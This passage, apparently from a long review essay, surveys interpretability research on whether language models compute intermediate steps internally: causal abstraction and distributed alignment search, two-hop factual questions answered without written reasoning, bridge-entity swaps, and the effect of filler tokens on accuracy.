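The condition about inputs rules out a different false candidate, the second hidden unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which only a patch can activate. A real representation of the sum should go from 5 to 7 when the prompt changes from 2 + 3 to 4 + 3, and stay at 5 when the prompt changes from 2 + 3 to 1 + 4. A by-product could behave the same way, so the other conditions are also necessary.

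The remaining test is whether correcting an error in the latent step also corrects the answer. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing the representation to "noun" should correct the judgment. Likewise, if our network answers 24 and a probe decodes 6 instead of 5, replacing the 6 with the network's usual representation of 5 should change the answer to 20. This intervention is needed because the two errors could occur together without one causing the other. Large numbers are harder both to add and to multiply, so a by-product might be wrong on the same prompts as the answer.

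*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's condition about errors, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task. It also objects to Harding's tying of representation to a task, because this makes explanations less general. This second objection has some merit if we want a general theory of what models represent. But we have to specify the task when we identify a latent step, because a step is always part of a particular computation. For example, Claude's representation of "Spanish" mattered for some tasks and not for others.

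### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction combines most of these conditions into one requirement. It starts by writing the proposed algorithm as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one:

S = a + b

Y = S × c

To intervene on S, we replace its rule with a fixed value, such as 7, and compute the rest as usual. With c = 4, Y becomes 28. A network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a translation, τ, that turns activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every permitted intervention,

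τ(network's result after the intervention) = algorithm's result after the translated intervention

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Real networks rarely achieve this perfectly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two results agree.

The simplest translation gives each variable its own group of neurons, but networks often spread several variables over the same neurons. Suppose that, at the equals sign, one neuron holds S + c and another holds S − c. For (2 + 3) × 4 they hold 9 and 1, and for the donor (1 + 6) × 2 they hold 9 and 5. Swapping in the donor's value for the first neuron changes nothing, and doing so for the second gives 14. Replacing only the sum would give 7 × 4 = 28, which neither swap produces, so a search through single neurons would not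 find the sum.

We can describe the same activations in new coordinates, (S, c). S is half the sum of the two neurons' activations, and c is half their difference. Swapping in a new value for S alone changes (5, 4) to (7, 4), and the network outputs 28.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such coordinates by gradient descent:

1. Choose a token, a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that the sum may occupy.
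2. Apply the same rotation to the hidden vectors of a base prompt and a donor prompt.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with the donor's, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the output with the donor's sum times the base prompt's multiplier. Adjust the rotation to make that answer more likely, without changing the network's weights.
5. Repeat for many pairs of prompts, then measure interchange accuracy.

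A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to use.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found directions for these two intermediate results with 100% interchange accuracy, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In the third layer, DAS's accuracy was 50%, which is chance. When they tested a different algorithm, which carries forward the identity of the first object, accuracy was near 50% in all three layers.

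They then tried to find a smaller subspace, inside the one for "the first pair matches", that carried the first object alone. Such a subspace should exist if the network had merely stored the two objects there. Accuracy was again at chance, which is good evidence that the network had already compared them.

The same check gave the opposite result in BERT. The model had to decide whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one word replaced, such as "taxi" with "car". DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words with 100% accuracy, but that subspace split almost perfectly (98%) into one part for each word. It therefore held copies of the two words that later layers could compare, rather than a computed relation.

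### Does every network implement every algorithm?

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple accounts of computation make it trivial, because under these accounts even a rock runs any program we like, given enough labels for its physical states. For example, if we label the rock's state at noon "S = 5" and its state a minute later "Y = 20", the rock has "computed" (2 + 3) × 4.

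A common reply is that the labels describe only what the rock did, not what it would have done with a different sum. David Chalmers therefore required a system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the program. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, and a rock with arbitrary labels would presumably fail it.

Sutter and colleagues show that the demand is still too weak if the translation can be any invertible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

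- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable.
- In every layer, some hidden state would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, with interventions limited to values that arise from real inputs. Roughly, this is because the translation can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. In the network that multiplies out the bracket, a complicated enough translation can identify 2, 3 and 4 from the hidden state, add 2 and 3, and label the state "S = 5, c = 4". When we change S to 7, the translation can select a hidden state that makes the remaining layers output 28. The swap succeeds on every prompt even though the network never adds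 2 and 3.

The theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists, but Sutter and colleagues could often find one by training. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights by using a flexible non-linear translation. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but its interchange accuracy was almost perfect throughout training. The theorem does not cover models with random weights or those early in training, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

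In the task with four objects, the algorithm that carries forward the first object stayed near 50% even with the flexible translation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this attempt failed because their translation network was too small, since the hidden state does seem to contain the object.

### Restricting the translation and testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear translations, as standard DAS does. This fits the way later layers read the residual stream, and it gave more sensible results on Pythia, where interchange accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

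Restricting translations to linear ones doesn't completely remove the problem. Linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have contributed something the model didn't. Linear translations could also miss real variables. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction, and a linear translation can't separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they know of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but most searches have assumed linearity, which weakens this as evidence that none exist.

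Their own reply relies on generalisation. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm in the minimal sense of the theorem, but deny that every such implementation is explanatory. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the results. If the child is comparing two judgements of sameness, the same method should also work when arrows replace the faces. An explanation that works only for the examples used to find it gives no reason to expect this.

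For our network, we could fit a rotation on some pairs of digits and test it on others, then on "two plus three" in words. Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the sentences with names. Their flexible translations worked on new sentences with familiar names, but interchange accuracy was low when the test used names absent from training. The test data therefore have to differ in the respect that the algorithm claims not to care about. (The accuracies that Geiger, Wu and colleagues report for DAS come from the data used to fit the rotations.)

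I think generalisation is the better of the two replies, because it doesn't require us to know in advance how networks store variables. But it doesn't specify how far a method must generalise, and a network that adds digits correctly may have no method for longer numbers. Researchers can use both replies and also repeat the search on a network with random weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran this random-weights test with linear DAS and found no improvement over chance in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

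### Several explanations of one network

Restricting the translation doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible subnetwork, or circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons in 536 consistent ways.

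They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, and another checks for "first but not second" or "second but not first". With two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match one of them to the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including matches for both algorithms. These translations only divided the activations of small groups of neurons into ranges, so they were far simpler than the translations in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

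The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may be more constrained than these toy networks, but nobody has shown this.

Whether this matters depends on our purpose. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls the output is enough if that is all we want. But to claim that the network adds before it multiplies, we also have to test rival algorithms, even if the add-first algorithm gets a perfect score. Swapping S = a + b tests the add-first algorithm, while separately swapping a × c and b × c tests the algorithm that multiplies first and then adds. If both tests succeed, the network may contain both algorithms, or the translations may be too flexible to tell them apart.

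A preference for simple algorithms also affects what counts as an error. Suppose a network gets every sum right except 2 + 3, for which it answers 6. We could say that it adds and makes one mistake, or that it perfectly follows the rule "add, except that 2 + 3 is 6". Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that we can speak of a misrepresentation only if we prefer the first description, although the second fits the network better. The first may still be more useful for predicting what the network does next.

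### Degrees of use

An interchange accuracy of 70% could mean that the network uses the sum on 70% of prompts and recalls memorised answers on the rest. It could also mean that the network uses the sum to some extent on every prompt, alongside another route, and that the swapped value outweighs the other route 70% of the time. Reporting the change in the scores for each prompt, rather than only an average, helps to separate these cases.

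*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* argues that models use latent thoughts to varying degrees. On a graph task, removing Coconut's latent thoughts hardly affected its accuracy. The paper then found the directions in the thoughts to which the model's loss was most sensitive, and multiplied the activations along them by factors of up to 100. At high factors, this changed significantly more answers than amplifying random directions did, so the thoughts could still affect the output.

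I think amplifying an activation is weaker evidence of use than the paper suggests. It shows that later layers can respond to the activation, but at its normal size the activation may make no difference. On arithmetic problems, amplifying random directions changed about as many answers as amplifying the sensitive ones. The strength of an effect is certainly a matter of degree, but the best way to measure it is to swap one value that the network itself produces for another.

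Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, propose four requirements for latent thoughts that replace written reasoning:

- **Causality.** Putting the thought in place of the written reasoning leaves the model's predictions for the following text unchanged.
- **Minimality.** The thought keeps what the output needs and discards the rest of the input.
- **Separability.** Thoughts that lead to different answers are distinguishable.
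- **Stability.** Different wordings of the same content give the same thought, and if several answers are possible, the thought preserves their probabilities.

Their measure of causality is

reasoning recovered = 1 − KL(with the thought) / KL(with nothing in its place)

where KL is the average divergence from the predictions that the model makes after reading the written reasoning. A score of 1 means that the thought is a perfect substitute. They compare it with the scores for a random vector and for a thought from another question, which is a useful control because such a thought carries general information about the task but not about this question.

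Three methods that use latent thoughts without special training failed all four requirements. Among the trained methods, CODI and a variant called SIM-CoT met all but minimality, and CoLaR met only separability and stability. The stability results are partial because Seddik and Fard have no measure yet for whether different wordings give the same thought. Wrong answers tended to occur with low scores on every measure, but this correlation doesn't show that faulty thoughts caused the errors.

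These requirements suit a thought that represents a whole piece of reasoning better than they suit a single step. A vector that held only the final answer, 20, could score well on causality without containing any intermediate value. The definition behind the requirements can even exclude a partial result, because two questions should have the same thought exactly when they give the model's possible outputs the same probabilities. If a model writes only the answer, (2 + 3) × 4 and (6 + 4) × 2 both lead to 20 and should share a thought, although one calculation passes through 5 and the other through 10. Minimality captures something important, because a vector with only the sum has discarded the separate digits. But a real step can fail this requirement too, since the residual stream often keeps old information alongside new results.

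### Reading the results together

The table below assumes that every test uses the same model, task, token and layer, and that the proposed intermediate value is the sum.

| Results | Most likely reading | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable; ablation and swaps have no effect | A by-product at this location, or one of several copies | Other tokens and layers, and all suspected copies together |
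| Decodable; ablation harmless, but swaps give the predicted answer | The network uses the value when it is there and has another route when it is not | Which backup takes over after ablation |
| Decodable; ablation harmful, but swaps don't give the predicted answer | The vector matters for something else, or the edits cause general damage | Sham edits of equal size, and rival intermediate values |
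| Not decodable; ablation harmful | The value is in a form the probe can't read, or the network uses a different value | More flexible probes, and rival algorithms |
| Swaps give the predicted answer, but each digit can also be swapped alone | The vector holds copies of the inputs, and any addition comes later | The same tests in later layers |
| Swaps work only on the kinds of input used to fit the translation | The translation may be doing the work | A simpler translation, and a network with random weights |
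| Swaps work, but normal inputs don't set the patched direction | The patch has opened a route that the network doesn't normally use | Swaps that stay close to natural activations |
| Swaps work on new kinds of input, the state follows a + b, the digits can't be swapped alone, and correcting a wrong sum corrects the answer | The sum is a step in the computation on these prompts | Rival algorithms, then a matched control to see whether the step improves accuracy |

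## Two-hop questions and arithmetic within one forward pass

An ordinary language model that has to immediately answer "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" can't write down "spider" first. To reason by way of the spider, it has to represent this bridge entity in one layer and use it in a later one. Two-hop questions are therefore a natural test of whether models reason in steps within a single forward pass.

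### Early evidence

In 2023, Press and colleagues measured how often language models fail a two-hop question even though they can answer each half separately. They called this rate the compositionality gap and found that it was substantial in several models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes the studies that followed as inconclusive. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues found stronger evidence for the first hop than for the second, and their results varied greatly between types of question. Biran and colleagues then found that models often formed the bridge entity but later layers didn't use it.

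One possible reason is timing. Transformers seem to keep many facts in the feed-forward parts of a few neighbouring layers. Suppose "spider" forms in layer 20, but the fact that spiders have eight legs sits in layer 10. By then the vector has already passed layer 10, so the model can't look the fact up. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with a method called back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and save the vector from a late layer.
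2. Run the model again, but insert the saved vector at an earlier layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and see whether a wrong answer becomes right.

Back-patching improved the models' answers, which suggests that the models had represented the bridge entity, but too late in the forward pass to use it. However, the vector passes through some layers twice, so the extra computation might also help in other ways. Trying many pairs of layers also makes it more likely that one of them produces the right answer by chance.

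### Ruling out shortcuts

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without using the bridge entity. Suppose we ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The first hop leads from Johansson to 1984, the bridge entity, and the second leads from 1984 to the United States. But many texts about Johansson mention the United States, so a model could guess the answer without working out the year.

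*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset that excludes questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training, as well as questions that models might guess from the frequency of the answer or from part of the wording. On the remaining questions, the best models scored 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. The models also represented the bridge entity more often on the types of question they did well on, although this is only a correlation.

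Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts because it is hard to check everything a large model was trained on. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 chains of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop questions and their answers, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, in 30 different wordings.

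The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the correct answers about the same probability as answers shuffled between questions, so they hadn't narrowed down the options.

Accuracy rose above chance when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on such a document can teach the model to link Russ directly to Showing, so this is weak evidence of a bridge step. Accuracy also rose when the prompt listed the facts, mixed with those of ten other chains. In that case the model doesn't need to retrieve anything from its weights.

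Their most informative experiment combined one invented fact with one real one. They taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favorite language or when it was released. Because Nadia is invented, no training text could have mentioned her alongside Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it would have scored around 65% even if it had always combined the facts it knew.

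### How many hops models can manage

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt combines real facts that are unlikely to have appeared together. One two-hop question asks which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is goldenrod.

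The dataset uses a limited number of templates, but a model that always gave each template's most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson, turning two hops into one. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Its errors when answering immediately therefore come mostly from failing to combine facts it knows.

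| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

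The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked an answer wrong if the response included any reasoning. This unusual set-up may have lowered the scores, but they could also be too high if the service sometimes hid the reasoning. Greenblatt puts the chance of a large overestimate at slightly under 10%. The 20-token limit on replies left little room for hidden reasoning, and Gemini's failure on four-hop questions also suggests that there was none.

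Accuracy depends on which facts a question uses as well as the number of hops. On a subset that Greenblatt expected to be more familiar, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

A related experiment suggests that the difficult part is looking up a fact that depends on an earlier result. When asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 89.0%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. A model can look up both numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

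Chaining is much easier when the model doesn't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, listing every possible input and its result. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and over 75% of the four-hop ones. A model can use attention to search a table in the prompt from many layers, but a fact stored in its weights may be available only at certain layers. The comparison isn't exact, because with tables the model only has to match strings.

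Progress on such tasks was fairly slow for several years. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the length of tasks that models could do without written reasoning doubled about once a year. It attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a large improvement. It can immediately answer some questions with four or five hops, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed about two or three.

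### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

Balesni and colleagues found evidence that the order of facts in the layers isn't the only problem. If it were, and facts were scattered evenly across layers, the first fact would sit below the second in about half of all pairs, so immediate answers should be right about 50% of the time. Instead, they were no better than guessing. The researchers also forced the right order by training only the lower layers on first-hop facts and only the middle layers on second-hop facts, but this didn't help.

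In another attempt, they rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. The model learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether having the bridge entity in the right layer would have been enough.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity is in the wrong form for the second hop. When a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce Hay as an output. When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to Hay as an input. This training doesn't require the two representations of Hay to match.

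In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch. The training data contained 273,600 two-hop questions with answers and 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions, so the model saw those facts only on their own. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, even when the first fact had appeared only on its own. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

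The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly by about layer 5, so the problem was in the layers above. Suppose the model learns "spiders have eight legs" as a single fact. The lower layers retrieve "eight" from the word "spider", so the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers instead receive a hidden representation of a spider and have to retrieve "eight" from it, which they were never trained to do for that fact.

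Two experiments support this explanation. For single facts, a linear map could predict the final vector almost perfectly from the one in layer 5, which suggests that little reasoning happens between them. The map was much less accurate for two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues then trained the upper layers further on single facts, with hidden vectors in place of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had been getting wrong, although this training included no two-hop questions.

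They also found a simpler remedy, which was to make the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. When the model infers "spider" as an intermediate answer, the top layers then process that representation with the same weights that had learned to look up facts about the word "spider".

| Model and data | Only the second fact new to two-hop use | Both facts new to two-hop use |
|---|---|---|
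| GPT-style, made-up facts | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, made-up facts | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real facts | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real facts | 74% | 62% |

The gain must come from reusing the same weights rather than from added depth, since the data still pass through eight layers. Sharing weights also made the bridge entity's hidden representation in layer 5 more similar to its representation as an input in layer 1, raising their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.81.

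These results may explain why Llama could combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts. In the mixed questions, the real fact always came second. During pretraining, Llama probably got a lot of practice using a fact like "Martin Odersky created Scala" when Scala was only implied, but it got no such practice with Hay's birthplace.

### When new combinations work without a bridge step

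Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, propose a smaller change to the training data. They add examples in which the model is given a bridge entity and repeats it, as in "spider → spider". Several kinds of small transformer trained only on single facts and these copying examples could answer two-hop questions. Accuracy was nearly perfect when each subject belonged to one chain, but fell steadily as the number of chains per subject rose to nine.

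The copying examples do force the model to connect the bridge entity as an output with the bridge entity as an input. But the model may still not use the bridge entity as a step. Lin and colleagues show this with a one-layer model that gives equal weight to every word in the question. It has a row of scores for each word, and adds the rows together:

score of an answer = sum of that answer's scores across the words of the question

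The scores below are invented, and treat each phrase as one word.

| | "spider" | "ant" | "eight" | "six" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "webs" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "the animal that spins" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "number of legs" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The model answers "eight" because "webs" slightly favours that answer, although no training example taught it this directly. It learned to output "spider" for webs, and either "spider" or "eight" for spiders, depending on the question. Gradient descent favours solutions in which rows share patterns, so the row for "webs" comes to resemble the row for "spider" and acquires some of its preference for "eight". Without copying examples, the 1 would be a 0, and the model would favour neither "eight" nor "six". Lin and colleagues prove that, for a large enough dataset with one chain per subject, this model answers two-hop questions correctly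 with the copying examples and fails without them.

A correct answer to a combination that never appeared in training therefore doesn't prove that the model used a bridge step. This weakens the claim by Balesni and colleagues that shortcuts can't explain their 20% result, because learning that Nadia likes Scala might also have created a direct link from Nadia to Scala's creator.

Lin and colleagues looked for such links in large pretrained models after fine-tuning them on single facts. Their prompts left out the middle relation, for example by saying that a novel, instead of its author, "was born in the city of". For questions the models had learned to answer, fine-tuning made the right city much more likely after these prompts. This is consistent with a direct link from the novel to the city, but a model might also process the prompt as if it were about the author, and so still use the bridge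 entity.

In small transformers, stronger regularisation, such as a larger penalty on weight size, improved accuracy on the harder versions of the task. It also made the model's hidden state after the first hop more similar to its representation of the bridge entity. Depending on regularisation, the same training data can thus lead a model to learn a direct link from question to answer or something closer to a real intermediate step.

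### Swapping the bridge entity

We can tell the two apart by changing the bridge entity inside the network. If "webs" leads directly to "eight", replacing the network's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" should leave the answer at 8. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this swap changed the answer to 6, and similar swaps gave the predicted answer more than half the time.

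Each swap uses two directions from the Jacobian lens, one for each word. The activation can be written as

h = c₁ × spider direction + c₂ × ant direction + everything else

The edit swaps c₁ and c₂ and leaves everything else unchanged. If c₁ is 3 and c₂ is 0.2, the edited activation has 0.2 of the spider direction and 3 of the ant direction. Anthropic's researchers make this swap at every token position and then let the model continue.

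A swap might succeed for the wrong reason if the spider direction already contains some of the answer "8", and the ant direction some of "6". In that case, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. The researchers compared the two kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Swaps of the bridge entity (here, the animal) took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number.

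They also tested how much of the effect depends on the lens. They found a direction for each bridge entity without using the lens, by averaging activations from different prompts that implied the entity. They then split each direction into a part in the J-space, which consists of combinations of a few Jacobian-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance.

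| What the researchers swapped, across 90 questions | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The Jacobian-lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the bridge entity's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

Even the 28% success rate seems to depend mostly on the J-space. When the researchers prevented the J-space values from changing in response to the edit, the rate fell to 6%. Later layers had apparently been turning the part outside the J-space back into J-space directions. The model therefore does not use most of the bridge entity's representation to answer these questions, although that part may matter for other tasks.

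*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) provides similar evidence from a different model and method. Google's Gemma-2-27B had to infer the task from prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", where the answer is Ottawa. The bridge entity is the country, which the prompt doesn't mention. The researchers took the output of two attention heads from a prompt whose answer was a country's telephone code and inserted it into a prompt whose answer was a capital.

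If these heads carry the country, the model should name the capital of the donor's country, which is not the correct answer to either original prompt. In one version of the test, this capital became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and reached the top ten at least 73% of the time. Before the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The donor activations came from real prompts, so this result is less likely to depend on unnatural hidden states. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B had a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism.

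A model should also be able to use the same representation of a bridge entity to answer different questions. Anthropic's researchers swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and Claude gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the number words.

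This makes the evidence from Opus 4.5's work on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 harder to assess. The patching that confirmed the order of the steps matters more here than the lens readout, because swaps work poorly on number words. Other prompts would allow a stricter test. For instance, replacing the intermediate sum 21 with 30 at the right depth should change the answer to 67.

The J-space matters for calculation in general. Deleting its most active directions harmed Sonnet 4.5's answers to school maths problems much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. Once the model has written down a partial result, it depends less on keeping that result in its activations.

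### Do the hops happen in order?

Liu, Liu and colleagues question in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) whether models resolve the hops one after another. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B on questions with two to four hops. To read a hidden vector, they inserted it into another prompt in place of a word and let the model describe it. They recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared in the description.

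In the table, the subject is the item named in the question, and the layers are averages for questions that Llama answered correctly.

| Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-hop questions, the answer became readable before the first bridge entity. At the end of the question, the whole order was reversed, with the answer appearing first and the first bridge entity only around layer 19. In GPT-J, however, the first bridge entity still became readable at the subject before the answer did, at layer 5.4 compared with layer 9.5 for the answer.

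Liu and colleagues explain this as a process of recall and extraction. Early layers recall many facts associated with the words of the question, possibly including the answer. Later attention layers then extract the relevant information. On this account, an early, rough guess at the answer can influence the final choice before the model has worked through every hop.

To test whether the early guess matters, they replaced activations in a normal run with activations from a run where they had added noise to the subject, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, early layers at the end of the question had more effect than those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama, the more capable model, early layers at the end of the question had much less effect than those at the subject. The early guess therefore seems to matter more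 in the weaker model. These interventions don't show which entity an activation carried, because the noise affects everything that depends on the subject.

The questions may have made guessing easier. Llama 3-8B correctly answered 41% of the four-hop questions for which it knew every fact, while much stronger models were near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. The datasets differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that real chains about people, places and organisations often connect things that also appear together in text. An answer that becomes readable in layer 4 may come from such an association.

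The swap results conflict with a strong version of recall and extraction, in which the model recalls the answer directly and the bridge entity is a by-product. If that version were true, changing the spider to an ant would have no effect on the answer. The results are compatible with a weaker version, which Liu and colleagues also allow, in which recalling the bridge entity makes the right answer easier to recall. The timing test still favours ordered steps, because swaps of the bridge entity took effect earlier than swaps of the answer.

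But the swaps used two-hop questions, and Liu and colleagues found no inversion with two hops either. Both sets of results fit a model that usually finds the bridge entity first on these questions. A model may also use both a real two-hop mechanism and a shortcut. According to Balesni and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Longer chains remain the harder case for the ordered account. The best test would use a model that reliably answers four-hop questions whose facts rarely appear together. Researchers could swap each of the three bridge entities separately and record the depths at which each swap changes the answer. If the model resolves the hops in order, swapping a later bridge entity should still change the answer at depths where swapping an earlier one no longer does.

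## Extra token positions with no content

A model that has to answer immediately can work on the whole question at only a few token positions. In "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", only the last few tokens before the answer come after everything the model needs. Putting ten dots between the question and the answer adds ten more such positions. The model might represent 74, for tungsten, at one dot and 6, for carbon, at another, then add them.

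Filler tokens add no layers, but they may help with a chain of dependent steps if a single vector holds too much information for the model to carry out all the steps well.

### A benefit that came with newer models

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) summarise the early evidence in *Reading Between the Dots*. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the written reasoning of commercial models with dots gave no benefit. Pfau and colleagues then showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that small transformers can learn to use dots, but only if their training includes written solutions to the task that split into parallel parts. Goyal and colleagues found gains on several benchmarks when the model had seen special pause tokens throughout pretraining, but mixed results when the tokens were introduced only in fine-tuning. It seemed that a model needed special training to use empty positions.

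Greenblatt contradicted this in December 2025 by reporting a gain on competition maths for Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* also tested the model on generated expressions with five to seven operations, using filler of varying length that counted from 1 up to the number shown.

| Count up to | Competition maths | Generated arithmetic |
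|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |

The content of the filler hardly mattered. On the competition problems, accuracy was 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of dummy Latin. A reader suggested that telling the model it would have extra space might have signalled that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this by keeping that statement in the prompt but leaving out the filler. Accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as without either, so the improvement came from the tokens themselves.

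Stating the problem five times instead of once also raised accuracy to 51%. This makes sense if the model lacks positions that come after the whole question, because every word in the four repeats comes after a complete copy of it.

The gain is small compared with that from written reasoning, with which Opus 4.5 solves 90.6% of the same problems. Greenblatt estimates that repeats or filler let a capable model solve problems that take people about 1.3 times as long as those it can solve without them.

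### Which models benefit, and on what

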